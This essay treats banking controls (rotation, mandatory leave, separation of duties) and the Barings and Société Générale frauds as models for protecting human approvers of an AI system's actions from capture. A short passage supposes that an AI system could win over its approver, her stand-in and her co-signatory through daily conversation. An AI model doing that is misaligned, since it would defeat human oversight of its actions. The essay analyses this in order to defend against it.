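# Rotation, mandatory leave and separation of duties as safeguards for the people who approve an AI system's actions

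## The three controls and the problem of a captured approver

Separation of duties, mandatory leave and rotation are rules about who does a job and for how long. Separation of duties divides the work of authorising, carrying out, recording and checking a task so that no one person can do all of it. Mandatory leave sends a person away for an unbroken period, without access to the work, while someone else does it. Rotation puts a new person in the post after a fixed term. Banks use all three, mostly against embezzlement, but auditing firms and inspectorates use rotation because they fear that people who spend years checking the same party will grow close to it. Companies that run AI systems may face the same difficulty when a system needs a person's approval to act, because one person may answer the same system's requests for months or years.

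### What capture is

An approver is a person who must consent before an action goes ahead, such as a manager who signs off a payment or an engineer who clears a change to a live computer system. Approvers are useful because they can refuse. A captured approver can still refuse but has come to serve the party under review, through trust, friendship, dependence, persuasion or gain. From the outside the process looks the same, because requests still arrive and the approver still signs them.

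Suppose a bank's buildings department asks to pay a contractor $80,000 on an invoice the contractor has inflated, and the approver signs. She may have made an honest error, misreading the rate when she compared the invoice with the contract. Once shown the right figure, she will refuse the next inflated invoice. She may have been tired after checking two hundred invoices that day, in which case she could miss an error in any invoice late in the queue, whoever sent it. Or the contractor may be paying her, which is collusion. Both sides know about the bargain, and it leaves evidence for an investigator to find.

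An approver can be captured without having made a bargain with anyone, and she may sincerely believe that she is doing her job. She has worked with the head of buildings for six years, he has always been honest with her, and at some point she stopped asking him for the contract. She may also stand to gain, for example if her bonus depends on the new branch opening on time, and capture can end in collusion.

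The usual remedies don't prevent capture. Training corrects errors and a shorter queue relieves fatigue, but a well-trained, well-rested approver can be just as biased towards one party. Capture is also hard to detect, because an approver who deals with an honest department and one who no longer questions a dishonest department can both produce a long run of approvals. This is a good reason to apply controls to everyone, based on a fixed schedule or their role, since controls triggered only by suspicion may never be used.

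### One payment, from request to reconciliation

In a bank that divides the work properly, five people handle the $80,000 payment. The head of buildings requests it. The approver, who works in another department, checks the request against the contract and approves it. A payments clerk sends the money. A bookkeeper records the payment in the general ledger, the bank's master record of its accounts. Some days later, a fifth person carries out the reconciliation, comparing the ledger with a record that someone else kept, the statement from the outside bank that handled the transfer.

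In *Internal Routine and Controls*, a chapter of its examiners' manual, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) says the purpose of separating duties is to ensure that no one person can "dominate a transaction from inception to completion". The FDIC insures deposits at American banks and examines many of them. A loan officer, for instance, should do only one of three things: make a loan, pay out the money, or take the repayments. People who sign official cheques should not reconcile the cheque ledger, and computer staff should not start transactions. Software can enforce this separation. If a bank puts a hold on a dormant account, a teller can open the account for a customer but cannot complete a transaction until a second person authorises it.

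Joint approval, which bankers call the four-eyes principle, is closely related to separation of duties. It requires two or more people to consent to the same step. The FDIC describes a physical version, in which two people hold separate keys to a vault, and claims that if both guard their keys "only collusion can bypass this control feature". That seems right for theft but too optimistic for capture, since a persuasive head of buildings can win over both signatories without either of them conspiring with the other. An influence like this, which can make several checkers fail together, is called a common cause.

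Reconciliation catches payments that somebody hid or misrecorded, but not an inflated invoice that a captured approver approved through the normal process. The ledger and the outside bank's statement both show $80,000, so the payment reconciles.

Examiners divide controls into preventive ones, which deter an unwanted event, and detective ones, which bring it to light afterwards. Separation of duties is mainly preventive, and the US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) emphasises preventive controls. Mandatory leave is mainly detective. Suppose a bookkeeper steals from a customer's account and hides the theft by moving balances whenever a statement falls due. When he is on leave, nobody moves them, and a colleague takes the customer's complaint. The FDIC calls leave policies "highly effective" against embezzlement because the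 embezzler usually has to be present to alter records and deal with enquiries.

Leave works differently on the approver. She has falsified no records, so no discrepancy appears when she is away. Her stand-in has no history with the head of buildings and may ask to see the contract behind the next invoice, or he may look at six years of approvals and conclude that the department is sound. Detection depends on him reading the request afresh, which is much less certain than noticing that the books no longer balance.

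Rotation limits tenure, the time a person has held a post or dealt with the same counterpart. If the approver took six years to stop asking questions, a three-year term might have ended the relationship while she still asked them, but the same term achieves very little if the head of buildings can charm a newcomer in a month. The FDIC treats rotation more as a form of leave. It advises auditors and senior officers to plan the moves, keep them secret from the staff concerned, and make them last long enough for irregularities to surface. The auditing profession has gone further than banks in pursuing a separate aim, which is to limit a relationship before it goes bad.

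### The Federal Reserve's procedure for leave

The US Federal Reserve turned the leave rule into a procedure in its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), which bankers cite as SR 96-37. On 20 December 1996, it sent the letter, with the steps in an attachment, to the heads of supervision at its regional Reserve Banks, who were to pass it on to every bank they supervised. The current version dates from October 2025, when the Federal Reserve removed references to reputational risk but kept the leave requirement.

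The regulator's entire argument depends on the premise that most internal fraud needs the "constant presence of the offender" to stay hidden, but the regulator gave no figures to support "most".

A bank first identifies its sensitive positions. These should include people who can execute transactions, sign for the bank or access its books, and people who can influence others to do so. Trading and wire transfers need particular attention, including staff there who also reconcile accounts or have other back-office duties, such as confirming and settling trades. Including people with influence is the closest the procedure comes to addressing capture. A manager who never touches the ledger still holds a sensitive position if the people who do touch it will do as he asks.

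People in these positions must then stay away for at least two consecutive weeks. The absence must "under all circumstances" last long enough for all pending transactions to clear and for someone independent to monitor the transactions that the absent person starts or processes. The bookkeeper's false entry, for example, can go unnoticed until the payment behind it settles and has to match somebody else's record. If he is back at work by then, he can explain away the mismatch.

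The remaining conditions stop an absent employee from carrying on as before. The bank must cut off remote access to its systems and records. It must also stop colleagues from acting on the absent employee's instructions, since phoning a willing assistant could work as well as logging in. And another employee must process the absent person's daily work, which the Federal Reserve calls "of primary importance". If the work is left until an offender returns, he handles it himself and nobody else examines it.

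A bank can use holidays, a temporary change of assignment or a mixture of the two, and a small bank can rotate its staff continuously instead. Managers may grant waivers, but they have to document them and tell the internal auditors who has one and why. The auditors should check that the bank follows the procedure and watch for ways around it.

The ban on relayed instructions probably matters more for a captured approver than its drafters expected. They were thinking of an embezzler who directs an accomplice, but a conscientious stand-in who is unsure about an invoice from the buildings department might also ring the approver to ask how she normally handles these. If she answers honestly, he adopts the judgement that her absence was meant to remove.

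### Older than the scandals

The two-week absence was already an established practice before the trading scandals of the 1990s. The Federal Reserve's letter mentions recent "significant trading losses caused by illegal activities", but it also calls the absence a basic tenet of internal control and refers to the need to "reemphasize" it.

In 1985, California expected all bank employees to take a two-week holiday. The state's Superintendent of Banks explained the policy in a letter of 4 June that year, replying to an enquiry. California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation now publishes the letter as *Two-Week Absence Policy* (1985). No statute or regulation required the holiday, but the Superintendent's department considered it a matter of safe and sound banking. Examiners had instructions to list violations in their reports, and a violation could lead to regulatory action.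 The letter also warned that the benefit may be lost if nobody else takes over the absent person's duties.

Its familiar reasoning is that a large embezzlement usually requires the embezzler's constant presence "in order to manipulate records, respond to inquiries from customers", and so on. The FDIC used nearly the same words in the March 2015 edition of its manual. Regulators have almost certainly copied one another or a common source, so their agreement about constant presence should count as one professional opinion shared by many offices. That opinion may well be correct, but repetition doesn't strengthen the evidence for it.

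Separation of duties in trading rooms also predates the scandals. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Proposed Statement of Policy Concerning Minimum Standards for Foreign Exchange* (1979), circulated that August, called for strict segregation between the staff who trade, those who keep the records and those who pay and receive money. Only operations staff were to send and receive the confirmations of each contract, and each bank was to reconcile the dealers' own position sheets with the general ledger every day. The council of regulators behind the draft presented it as reinforcing procedures that banks already used widely.

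Banks have also used quite different defences. Lan, Ma and Kong (2026), in *The Guardians Guarded*, studied the archives of a Shanghai bank from 1915 to 1949 and found that it relied on close internal monitoring, careers that rewarded good conduct, and outside guarantors who bore part of the risk if an employee was dishonest. They credit these defences with keeping fraud fairly low while the economy was stable.

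Mandatory leave became broader and more formal in the 1990s. In 1995, the year Nick Leeson's trading brought down Barings, a trader at the New York office of Japan's Daiwa Bank admitted to $1.1 billion in losses over eleven years. New York's banking superintendent, Neil Levin, responded with a letter to the state's bankers in August 1996, four months before the Federal Reserve acted. Arndorfer's *Spare change* reported at the time that Levin wanted every bank to require two weeks' leave for staff who carried out transactions or could alter official records, and that he strongly recommended including all traders. Staff on leave should not enter the premises or have remote computer access. Banks should put exceptions in writing and not keep granting them to the same people. Limiting repeat exceptions is sensible because an employee with something to hide has a strong reason to seem indispensable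 every year.

New York loosened its rule in 2022. Mayer Brown's *Required Absence Guidance Issued by New York Department of Financial Services* (2022) summarises the change. Small banks had complained that they lacked the staff to cover two-week gaps, and some respondents argued that technology now made employees easier to monitor. Since 15 November 2022, each bank has written its own policy on which posts are sensitive, what counts as absence and how long the absence should last. Sensitive posts include at least those whose holders can change the books or influence others to change them, those with privileged access to computer systems, and those dealing in certain riskier products. A bank can keep the two-week absence if it documents a review of its controls. The federal guidance did not change. Mayer Brown, a law firm, notes that this guidance is not legally binding, though examiners often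 use it.

India went the other way. Its central bank had suggested in 2015 that leave should last "a few days (say 10 working days)", according to Business Today's *Bank employees working in sensitive positions to get surprise leaves* (2021). The Reserve Bank of India's *Mandatory Leave for Employees Posted in Sensitive Positions or Areas of Operation* (2021) required at least ten working days of leave every year, in a single spell and without notice to the employee. Lele's *Send bank staff in sensitive operations on leave without intimation* lists treasury operations and currency chests, the vaults where banks store notes for the central bank, as examples of sensitive posts. Surprise matters because an employee who knows the date can hide evidence of wrongdoing beforehand or brief a friend.

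The Reserve Bank of India (2025) has since withdrawn the circular and moved the rule into its general Directions for commercial banks, which also require a staff rotation policy. Auditors must report breaches however good the excuse looks, and must comprehensively examine the decisions of anyone the bank failed to rotate or send on leave. This review is a sensible fallback that the American guidance lacks.

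Of the two newer rules, New York's lets a bank allow absent staff e-mail and instant messaging while it blocks the accounting systems, and India's exempts corporate e-mail. These exceptions are of little use to an embezzler who has to alter a ledger. But capture works through conversation, so leave does little to interrupt it if an approver spends her two weeks exchanging messages with the head of buildings or with her stand-in.

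An AI system that sends requests to the same approver every working day can also influence her through conversation, and it may be talking to her stand-in and her fellow signatory as well. Whether the bankers' controls could limit its influence depends on whether capture builds up slowly, whether someone must be constantly present to hide it, and whether the people who check are independent of one another.

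## Why the controls should work: models of capture and concealment

Simple arithmetic shows how much the effectiveness of the controls depends on how capture and concealment happen. The rates in the models below are assumed for illustration, so the useful part is how the results change from one case to the next.

### Rotation and the speed of capture

Suppose a bank needs an approver for the buildings department's payments over the next 24 months. It can keep one person in the post throughout or appoint four people in turn, for six months each. Assume that each approver starts with no ties to the head of buildings, that all are equally able to resist him, and that a captured approver stays captured until she leaves the post.

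If the capture rate is a constant 5% a month, an approver who is still independent runs the same risk every month, however long she has been in the job. Her chance of still being independent after t months is e^(−λt), where λ is the capture rate. After 24 months that chance is 30%, so the chance that she has been captured is 70%. If four approvers serve six months each instead, the chance that at least one is captured is also 70%, because each has a 26% chance of capture and the chance that all four escape it is 30%.

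Rotation does change how long a captured person holds the post. If the head of buildings wins over an approver at the end of her third month, she signs his invoices for another 21 months if she serves the full two years, but only for another three if she serves six months. For a term of T months, the average share of the time that the post is in captured hands is

1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

where the fraction after the minus sign is the average share of the term for which the approver is still independent. The formula gives 42% for one 24-month term and 14% for six-month terms, or about ten months of the two years against a little over three.

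The risk of capture may instead grow with familiarity. If the monthly rate is t/240, where t is the approver's tenure in months, it rises from zero on her first day to 2.5% after six months and 10% after two years. A lone approver's chance of capture over the two years is 70%, as before. But if four approvers serve six months each, none stays long enough to reach the higher rates, and the chance that at least one is captured is only 26%.

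Capture may instead depend entirely on the first meeting. Suppose one approver in ten trusts the head of buildings immediately and the other nine never will. With a single approver, the chance of capture is 10%. Rotation through four approvers gives him four people to try, which raises the chance that he captures at least one to 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%.

| Pattern of capture | At least one capture: one approver | At least one capture: four approvers | Share of time in captured hands: one approver | Share of time in captured hands: four approvers |
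|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 5% a month | 70% | 70% | 42% | 14% |
| Rising with tenure, t/240 a month | 70% | 26% | 29% | 2% |
| 10% at first contact, none later | 10% | 34% | 10% | 10% |

How much this matters depends on what the head of buildings wants. If he needs a single signature on one very large invoice, he needs only one captured approver, and rotation more than triples the chance of that in the first-contact case. If he wants to pad every monthly invoice for a year, he needs twelve lenient months in a row. With a constant capture rate, he has a 45% chance of that under a single approver and no chance under six-month terms. Even in the first-contact case, six-month terms cut his chance from 10% to about 3%, because he would need two captured approvers in a row.

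So rotation helps if capture is slow or if the harm requires an approver to stay captured. It hurts if first contact determines whether an approver is captured and one approval is enough to cause the harm. Theoretical models can't settle which pattern fits an AI system's persuasion, so that question needs empirical evidence.

Most approvers probably face both kinds of risk. If each has a 10% chance of being captured at the first meeting and then faces the rate that rises with tenure, a single approver who serves for two years has a 73% chance of capture. Dividing the two years among three approvers for eight months each, or four for six months each, lowers the chance of at least one capture to about 51%. Monthly rotation raises it to 92%, because the head of buildings meets 24 approvers. A term can therefore be too short as well as too long, and the best length depends on two rates that a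 bank is unlikely to know.

The assumptions also make rotation look better than it is. An outgoing approver who tells her successor that the buildings department is sound passes on some of her own capture. The head of buildings may learn from each approver which arguments work on the next. Someone who returns to the post after a short gap can resume the old friendship, which is why a rotation rule needs a cooling-off period, a minimum time before the person may come back. A newcomer knows less about building costs, so she may make more honest errors than her predecessor.

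### Leave and how often a fraud needs attention

How well mandatory leave works depends on how often the concealment needs upkeep. Suppose the bookkeeper has to move a balance or answer a customer at random times, every τ days on average. The chance that this happens at least once during an absence of L days is then 1 − e^(−L/τ).

If a fraud needs attention every 5 days on average, there is a 94% chance that it will need attention during a two-week absence. The chance falls to 37% if the fraud needs attention every 30 days, and to 4% if it needs attention once a year. The two-week rule therefore works well only against frauds that need attention every few days. For a 90% chance, the absence must last about 2.3 times the average interval, τ, or 12 days for the first fraud and 69 days for the second.

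The substitute must also notice the discrepancies that reach him. If he recognises only half of them, the chance of detection in two weeks falls from 94% to 75% for the fraud that needs attention every 5 days, and from 37% to 21% for the other.

Assuming that leave falls at random times can also make it look more effective than it is. A bookkeeper who has to cover up a false balance only on the last day of each month can safely take his holiday in the first two weeks of a month, every year. India's rule that leave must come without notice stops him from scheduling his absence between those dates.

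A captured approver has no concealment to maintain, but the same calculation applies if τ is the average gap between inflated invoices. If these average one a month and a stand-in challenges half of those he sees, two weeks of leave expose the problem 21% of the time. However, the head of buildings can hold back an invoice until the approver he knows returns, whereas the bookkeeper cannot postpone a customer's complaint. Leave may therefore expose nothing if he knows about it, even if he learns of it only once it has begun. Auditors could compare his submissions during her absences with those at other times, though a lull would have many innocent explanations.

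### Joint approval and common causes

If two approvers each have a 10% chance of capture and fail independently, both will fail 1% of the time. A shared cause makes joint failure more likely. Suppose 30% of each person's risk comes from a persuasive presentation that both attend. The presentation then has a 3% chance of winning over both at once, and each approver has roughly a 7% chance of capture for separate reasons. The chance that both fail is about 3% plus 7% of 7%, or 3.5%.

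Adding a third approver helps little. She would cut the chance of joint failure from 1% to 0.1% if the approvers were completely independent, but with the common cause she cuts it only from 3.5% to 3.0%, and no number of further approvers can bring it below 3%. The bank would gain more by halving the common cause, for example by having the second approver read the contract herself instead of attending the presentation. If that left each person's total risk at 10%, two approvers would fail together about 2.2% of the time, less often than three would in the original arrangement.

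### What a supervisor gains from the people she supervises

In these models, capture happens at some rate, much as machine parts wear out. Economists have instead asked what a supervisor gains by siding with the person she supervises, and why the two keep a bargain that no court would enforce.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper that preceded his 1986 journal article, set out the basic model. The model has three people: a principal who wants the work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who observes things about the agent that the principal cannot see. The agent finds effort unpleasant, and the principal cannot see it. The agent and the supervisor both dislike risk, so each prefers a steady income to an uncertain one with the same average.

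In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a production engineer tests a sample and reports how many faults she found. The principal cannot tie pay to true quality because he sees only that the parts have arrived and what the engineer reported.

If every payment among the employer, the engineer and the worker is visible, the employer can pay the engineer a fixed wage. This gives her no reason to lie, and it is also the cheapest way to employ someone who dislikes risk. He can then pay the worker less when the engineer reports more faults, and he is as well informed as if he had tested the parts himself.

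This arrangement fails if the worker can secretly pay the engineer. Every fault in the report costs him money, so both can gain if she reports fewer faults and he shares the savings with her. In this example, the principal cannot get any information from the engineer, however much he pays her, and would do better not to employ one. Tirole calls this result extreme. If some later outcome reflects the quality of the parts, the principal can tie the engineer's pay to it and give her a reason to be strict. And if she did not mind risk at all, she could take on the whole profit or loss herself, and covering for the worker would then only lose her money.

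Tirole thought the hidden rewards would seldom be cash, since cash can serve as evidence. For example, workers reward a lenient foreman by not striking or complaining to his superiors, and defence contractors give jobs to civil servants who dealt with them. He also counted mutual affection and respect as rewards, which brings his theory close to capture through friendship. By this definition, the head of buildings is rewarding the approver if he makes her working day more pleasant, even though neither would describe it that way.

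Tirole argues that the agent is better placed than the principal to secure the supervisor's loyalty, even though she may have worked for the principal for years too. The agent knows how hard he worked, and usually what the supervisor saw, so he can tell at once whether she has kept their agreement. The principal would need a very long record to learn which of them she is loyal to.

Tirole offers two remedies that apply directly to approvers. One is to make supervisors switch agents fairly often, because a longer relationship makes an unspoken bargain easier to enforce. The other is to replace discretion with impersonal rules. For instance, an approver who must withhold payment until the contract is attached to the request has less room to favour a friend than one who is told to use good judgement.

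Tirole has only thin evidence that organisations keep relationships short to prevent collusion. He points to France's elite civil servants, who move between organisations, to outside consultants, and to the anonymous referees of academic journals. All three fit the theory, but firms also hire consultants for their expertise, and Tirole describes much of his support as casual observation. He is more convincing about why such evidence is limited. Organisations that fear collusion design their rules to prevent it, so observed collusion understates how much the threat has shaped them.

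Tirole also gives a case for long relationships, drawn from earlier economists. People who expect to deal with each other for years have less reason to exploit each other in the short term, and a long record makes it easier to tell poor effort from bad luck. Rotation gives up some of both benefits. It also doesn't guarantee honesty, since a sense of honour, or reluctance to hurt someone face to face, can hold a dishonest bargain together even in a brief relationship. Tirole asks "Who will take care of the caretakers?" about police who investigate the police, and the same question applies to any added layer of supervisors.

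In Tirole's model, the supervisor investigates and then lies about what she found. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a bargain in which the agent pays her to stop investigating. The approver who no longer asks for the contract is more like this second supervisor, whether or not she gets anything in return, because she has made no finding to lie about. Bac and Kucuksenel conclude that the principal can disregard this kind of collusion when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. That supports making checks easy. An approver who sees the contract rate beside the invoice rate on one screen gains less by skipping the check than one who must search an archive.

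### How long a bargain needs to last

The length of a relationship matters to people who trade favours for gain. Suppose that each month the approver improperly approves an invoice worth $3,000 to the head of buildings, who then does her a favour that costs him $2,000. If he ever fails to return the favour, she never approves another. Cheating saves him $2,000 now but loses him the $1,000 he would have gained in each further month that she stayed. Ignoring interest, he keeps returning the favour as long as he expects her to stay at least two more months.

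If the bank moves approvers at random, with a one-in-six chance each month, he expects her to stay another five months and the bargain survives. If the chance is one in two, he expects only one more month and would rather cheat. She can foresee this, so she has no reason to wave through the first invoice. Rotation can thus prevent a bargain as well as end one, but approvers' terms may have to be very short.

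Rotation is much weaker when the approver's reward is cheap to provide. If a favour costs the person offering it $100, as friendliness and small courtesies might, he keeps his side of the bargain even when the approver has a one-in-two chance of leaving each month. Shorter terms therefore do least to break the bargains that most resemble friendship.

In strict logic, a fixed, known final date should be more effective than a random one. The head of buildings has no reason to return the last favour, so the approver refuses the last invoice. The head of buildings then has no reason to return the favour before that, and the same reasoning applies back to the first exchange, so the bargain never begins. People seldom reason this strictly. Tirole cites 1982 work by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showing that cooperation can emerge even in a finite series of dealings when the parties lack full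 information about each other.

*The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) uses the same foundation for a theory of how public agencies change over time. In the model, an interest group captures the agency that regulates it through repeated dealings. The long-run outcome depends on how patient the government, the regulator and the regulated firm are, and on what each knows. Institutions matter because they make side bargains easier or harder to keep. This gives some support to the idea that capture takes time, but in the model its speed depends on the people and the rules, so a bank could not copy a six-month term from another organisation and expect the same result.

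Rotating reviewers has a further weakness when the party under review stays in place. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models a firm that can reward lenient regulators either with secret bribes or with good jobs after they leave office. The firm may prefer to offer jobs because everyone can see them. Each new regulator can observe what happened to the last one and infer that the firm rewards leniency. The firm's reputation sustains the bargain, as a long personal relationship does in Tirole's theory, and rotation leaves that reputation intact. If the head of buildings is known for finding good jobs for his former approvers, a new approver may realise that he rewards leniency before she has met him.

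De Chiara and Schwarz find that it is usually more efficient to make such jobs conditional on what the regulator reported than to ban them. A bank might, for example, let an approver move to the buildings department only if her record included well-founded refusals. That would reward strictness, but it would also tempt her to refuse sound invoices to look strict.

### Dividing the supervisor's power

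Shorter terms limit how long one supervisor holds the power to be lenient. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, instead examined dividing that power among several regulators at the same time. They assumed that every regulator would accept a profitable side bargain, and that the government had to choose a structure accordingly.

Laffont and Martimort showed that splitting the tasks and means of monitoring among regulators can protect the government against capture, because each regulator has less discretion to misuse. In the bank, one officer might hold the contract with its agreed rates and another the surveyor's record of the work done. Neither could tell from her own papers how much of an $80,000 invoice was padding, so neither would know what her silence was worth to the head of buildings. This protection is missing when two signatories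 read the same file, so the theory supports separation of duties more directly than it supports joint approval.

The result that separation helps depends on the regulators proposing the side bargains and the agent accepting them whatever his characteristics, such as whether his costs are high or low. Competition between the regulators then makes it easier for the government to write rules that no side bargain can defeat. Laffont and Martimort found that this held under different assumptions about the agent's preferences. But in the bank, the head of buildings makes the approaches and can approach both officers, so the proof does not apply without further argument.

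Dividing power also creates officials with separate loyalties. Estache and Martimort's *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions* urges economists to treat a government as many bodies, each with its own constituency and regulatory tools. In a bank, two approvers who answer to different managers are less likely to both want a branch to open on time, which removes one reason they might both fail. If both managers' bonuses depend on the opening, the division provides little of this protection.

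The theory of collusion assumes that supervisors weigh the rewards they can get from the agent. Shorter terms deter collusion by taking away future rewards, and separation deters it by making each person's cooperation worth less. The theory fits less well when an approver sincerely believes that the head of buildings is right. She expects no reward, so the prospect of leaving in three months gives her no reason to be stricter today. Rotation or a second approver can then help only by bringing in someone the head of buildings has not persuaded.

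## Barings and Société Générale: what the inquiries found

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 after a fraud in its Singapore office, which had let one man both trade and keep the books. Société Générale, one of France's largest banks, separated these duties by placing traders and bookkeepers in different divisions, yet fraud by a trader named Jérôme Kerviel still cost the bank €4.9 billion.

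### Barings: one man in both offices

The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, summarised the official inquiry's report, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), to Parliament on 18 July 1995. According to Hansard (1995), the official record of debates, he said that the board had trouble getting information from Singapore and that Nick Leeson, the trader responsible, declined to cooperate. The board could not establish Leeson's motives or whether he had acted alone.

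Leeson became general manager and head trader of Barings Futures Singapore in 1992 and began hiding losses almost at once. His authorised business was arbitrage, which meant buying futures contracts on the Singapore or Osaka exchange and selling matching ones on the other when prices differed slightly. Matched trades carry little risk because, when the market falls, the bank gains on one exchange roughly what it loses on the other. Leeson instead placed large unmatched bets on Japanese shares and government bonds. He also sold options, which exposed the group to unlimited losses, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

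An independent back office would have seen Leeson's bets when it settled them, but in Singapore he ran the back office as well as trading. Euromoney's *Why Barings was doomed* adds that he had developed and installed the back office's system. He could make a trade, choose how to record it and answer any questions about it.

Leeson hid the losses in account 88888, nominally an account for trading errors. Gleeson (1995), in *How Leeson's deceit went unchecked for months*, explained the method from a confidential report that investigators wrote for Barings' administrators. Staff and directors in Singapore believed that the account belonged to London, but nobody reported it to London. Leeson told his staff to shred the office copy of the account's statements and give him the top copy, which would normally have gone to a customer.

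Leeson also had to deceive the exchange, which demanded a deposit, called margin, against each client's possible losses. He set the account's positions against another Barings client's opposite positions, so the exchange calculated a smaller deposit than his bets required.

At the end of each month, Nick Leeson apparently credited the error account with enough money to shrink its huge debt to a size that genuine errors might produce. He balanced the books by recording that an outside party owed Barings the same amount. He reversed the entries the next day, or later if he was out of the office. When auditors queried the false debt for December 1994, they received a forged confirmation and then fabricated evidence that the debtor had paid.

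Leeson, like a bookkeeper who needs to act only at month end, could have taken two weeks' leave between entries, and his staff could have shredded the statements for account 88888 while he was away. A stand-in with real authority over the accounts might have asked what 88888 was, but one who followed the standing instructions would have kept it hidden.

The administrators' investigators relied largely on conversations with three Barings managers, who had good reason to stress Leeson's cunning. A court later barred one of them, the global head of settlements, from being a company director for five years. Even so, their account reflects badly on the bank as well as on Leeson.

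### The audit that changed nothing

Barings had early notice that its Singapore arrangements were unsafe. In March 1992 its most senior executive there wrote to London that the group was in danger of "setting up a structure which will subsequently prove to be disastrous". *The Role of the Regulators in the Collapse of Barings* (Mahmood, 1995) quotes this letter and an internal audit from August 1994 that identified the problem. The auditors found the individual controls satisfactory but saw a significant risk that the general manager could override them. As the key manager in both the front and back offices, he could start a transaction and then make sure it was settled and recorded as he wished.

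The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the audit warned of an "excessive concentration of powers". *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank* (Gleeson and Eisenhammer, 1995) reported that the audit called for Leeson to stop supervising the accounts immediately. Barings could still have survived disclosure of its hidden losses, which passed £200 million only by the end of that year, against group capital of about £350 million.

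One reason for the delay was that nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for Leeson at any time in 1994. He nominally reported to several managers through different lines, so it was unclear who had to act. In October the bank sent its group treasurer to Singapore to question him, but Leeson arranged at the last minute to be in London.

More meetings followed in November and December. The managers who had complained about vague answers from Singapore commissioned a report, which satisfied them on the cost of funding. The treasurer still wanted a reconciliation of the client loans, so Barings gave the job to its regional operations director and to Leeson, who was now involved in every task that separation of duties assigns to different people.

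The bank also asked an executive to go to Singapore and supervise the back office, but he declined. The head of the Singapore office did not accept that Leeson should share his responsibility for settlements until around 6 February 1995, some three weeks before the collapse. By then the exchange had asked about account 88888 by number. The Independent reported that the exchange sought an explanation on 5 January for a $100 million discrepancy in the account's margin payments, and wrote to the operations director six days later when it did not get a proper answer.

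### Why London kept sending money

Leeson needed cash for the exchange, and most of it came from London. At the end of each trading day, he or one of his staff requested a round sum. The London settlements office calculated how much margin the clients' positions required, which was less than Singapore had requested. According to Gleeson, London appears to have assumed that the rest supported trading by another group company, Baring Securities Japan. But that company got its funding elsewhere. Nobody fully reconciled the payments with the positions, and the unexplained amount grew from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million on 24 February 1995.

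Senior managers at Barings seem to have thought they were lending to clients. As Clarke told Parliament, they did not ask why the loans exceeded £300 million when the clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral, and the credit committee never formally reviewed the loans.

Leeson's reported profits also gave managers a reason to leave him alone. At one point, Barings' managers acknowledged that his supposed arbitrage produced more than 60% of the group's worldwide derivatives revenue. The draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million, after the bank had set aside the same amount for bonuses. Gordon Brown, replying to Clarke for the opposition, concluded from the inquiry's report that senior executives' pay depended heavily on derivatives profits. People in that position can gain from a fraud without knowing that it exists, so Leeson had no need to bribe them.

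Barings' hidden loss was over £20 million at the end of 1993, over £200 million a year later and £827 million by the collapse. The Reserve Bank of Australia puts it at £927 million, including the cost of closing the positions. A quarter of the group's eventual gross loss came on a single day. Rotation and annual leave happen months apart, far too rarely to keep up with a loss that quadruples in eight weeks, but a daily reconciliation in London could have done so.

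A change of auditor did not help either. Deloitte & Touche audited the Singapore company for 1992 and 1993, and Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)* records that the High Court found its work negligent. Coopers & Lybrand audited the 1994 accounts and judged the controls satisfactory, although Leeson still ran both offices. The new auditors had no long friendship with him to bias them, but they depended on evidence that he could forge, which could deceive a new auditor as easily as a familiar one.

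The courts blamed the managers too. An English judge disqualified three directors for between four and six years, partly because they had left Leeson in full control of both the front and back offices, according to the University of Zurich's *Directors' Duties*. He held that directors may delegate work and trust the people who do it "to a reasonable extent", but must still supervise them. In the later case against the auditors, the judge said that management had funded Leeson "without any serious attempt" to investigate why he needed the money, according to BCR Publishing's *High Court finds Deloitte & Touche negligent in its audit of Barings*.

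### Société Générale: separate offices, false trades

Barings shows the danger of not separating duties, which few bankers would have disputed even in 1992. Kerviel's fraud at Société Générale is more instructive because the bank had separate offices and their staff mostly did what the procedures required.

The fullest account is *Mission Green*, a report by Société Générale's internal inspectors dated 20 May 2008. The inspectors had an obvious interest in describing a clever deception, and they could not question Kerviel's assistant or his former manager. But they listed dozens of warnings that the bank had missed, which makes the report more credible.

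Kerviel traded turbo warrants, which let clients bet on a share or index with borrowed money and expire if the price crosses a set level. His job included balancing the bank's exposure, and his whole desk was limited to €125 million of net market risk. From 2005 he also placed unauthorised bets on the direction of prices, which grew from about €10 million to about €140 million in August 2006. In 2007 he moved into index futures, where his position twice reached about €30 billion.

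Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at Société Générale, had closed his index positions by the end of 2007 with a secret profit of about €1.5 billion. Between 2 and 18 January 2008, he bet €49 billion that share indices would rise. The bank discovered the position on 20 January and sold it over the next three days at a loss of €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after the earlier profit.

He hid both the bets and their results, including the profits, which were far too large for his authorised business.

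| Method | Number found | What it hid | How it escaped the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious trades that seemed to balance a real bet | 947 | The size of the bet and any gain or loss still open | Kerviel cancelled them before confirmation or settlement |
| Fictitious purchases and sales of the same quantity at different prices | 115 | Gains and losses from bets he had closed | Kerviel cancelled these in time as well |
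| False provisions, which are adjustments to a portfolio's value | At least 9 | Profits during the month | Staff checked provisions only at month end |
| Forged e-mails | 7 | The falsity of his explanations | Controllers accepted them as evidence |

On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in Solarworld, a German company, at €63 each and a sale of the same number at €53. The two entries left the bank's shareholding unchanged but created an imaginary loss of €22.7 million, which offset part of a real gain.

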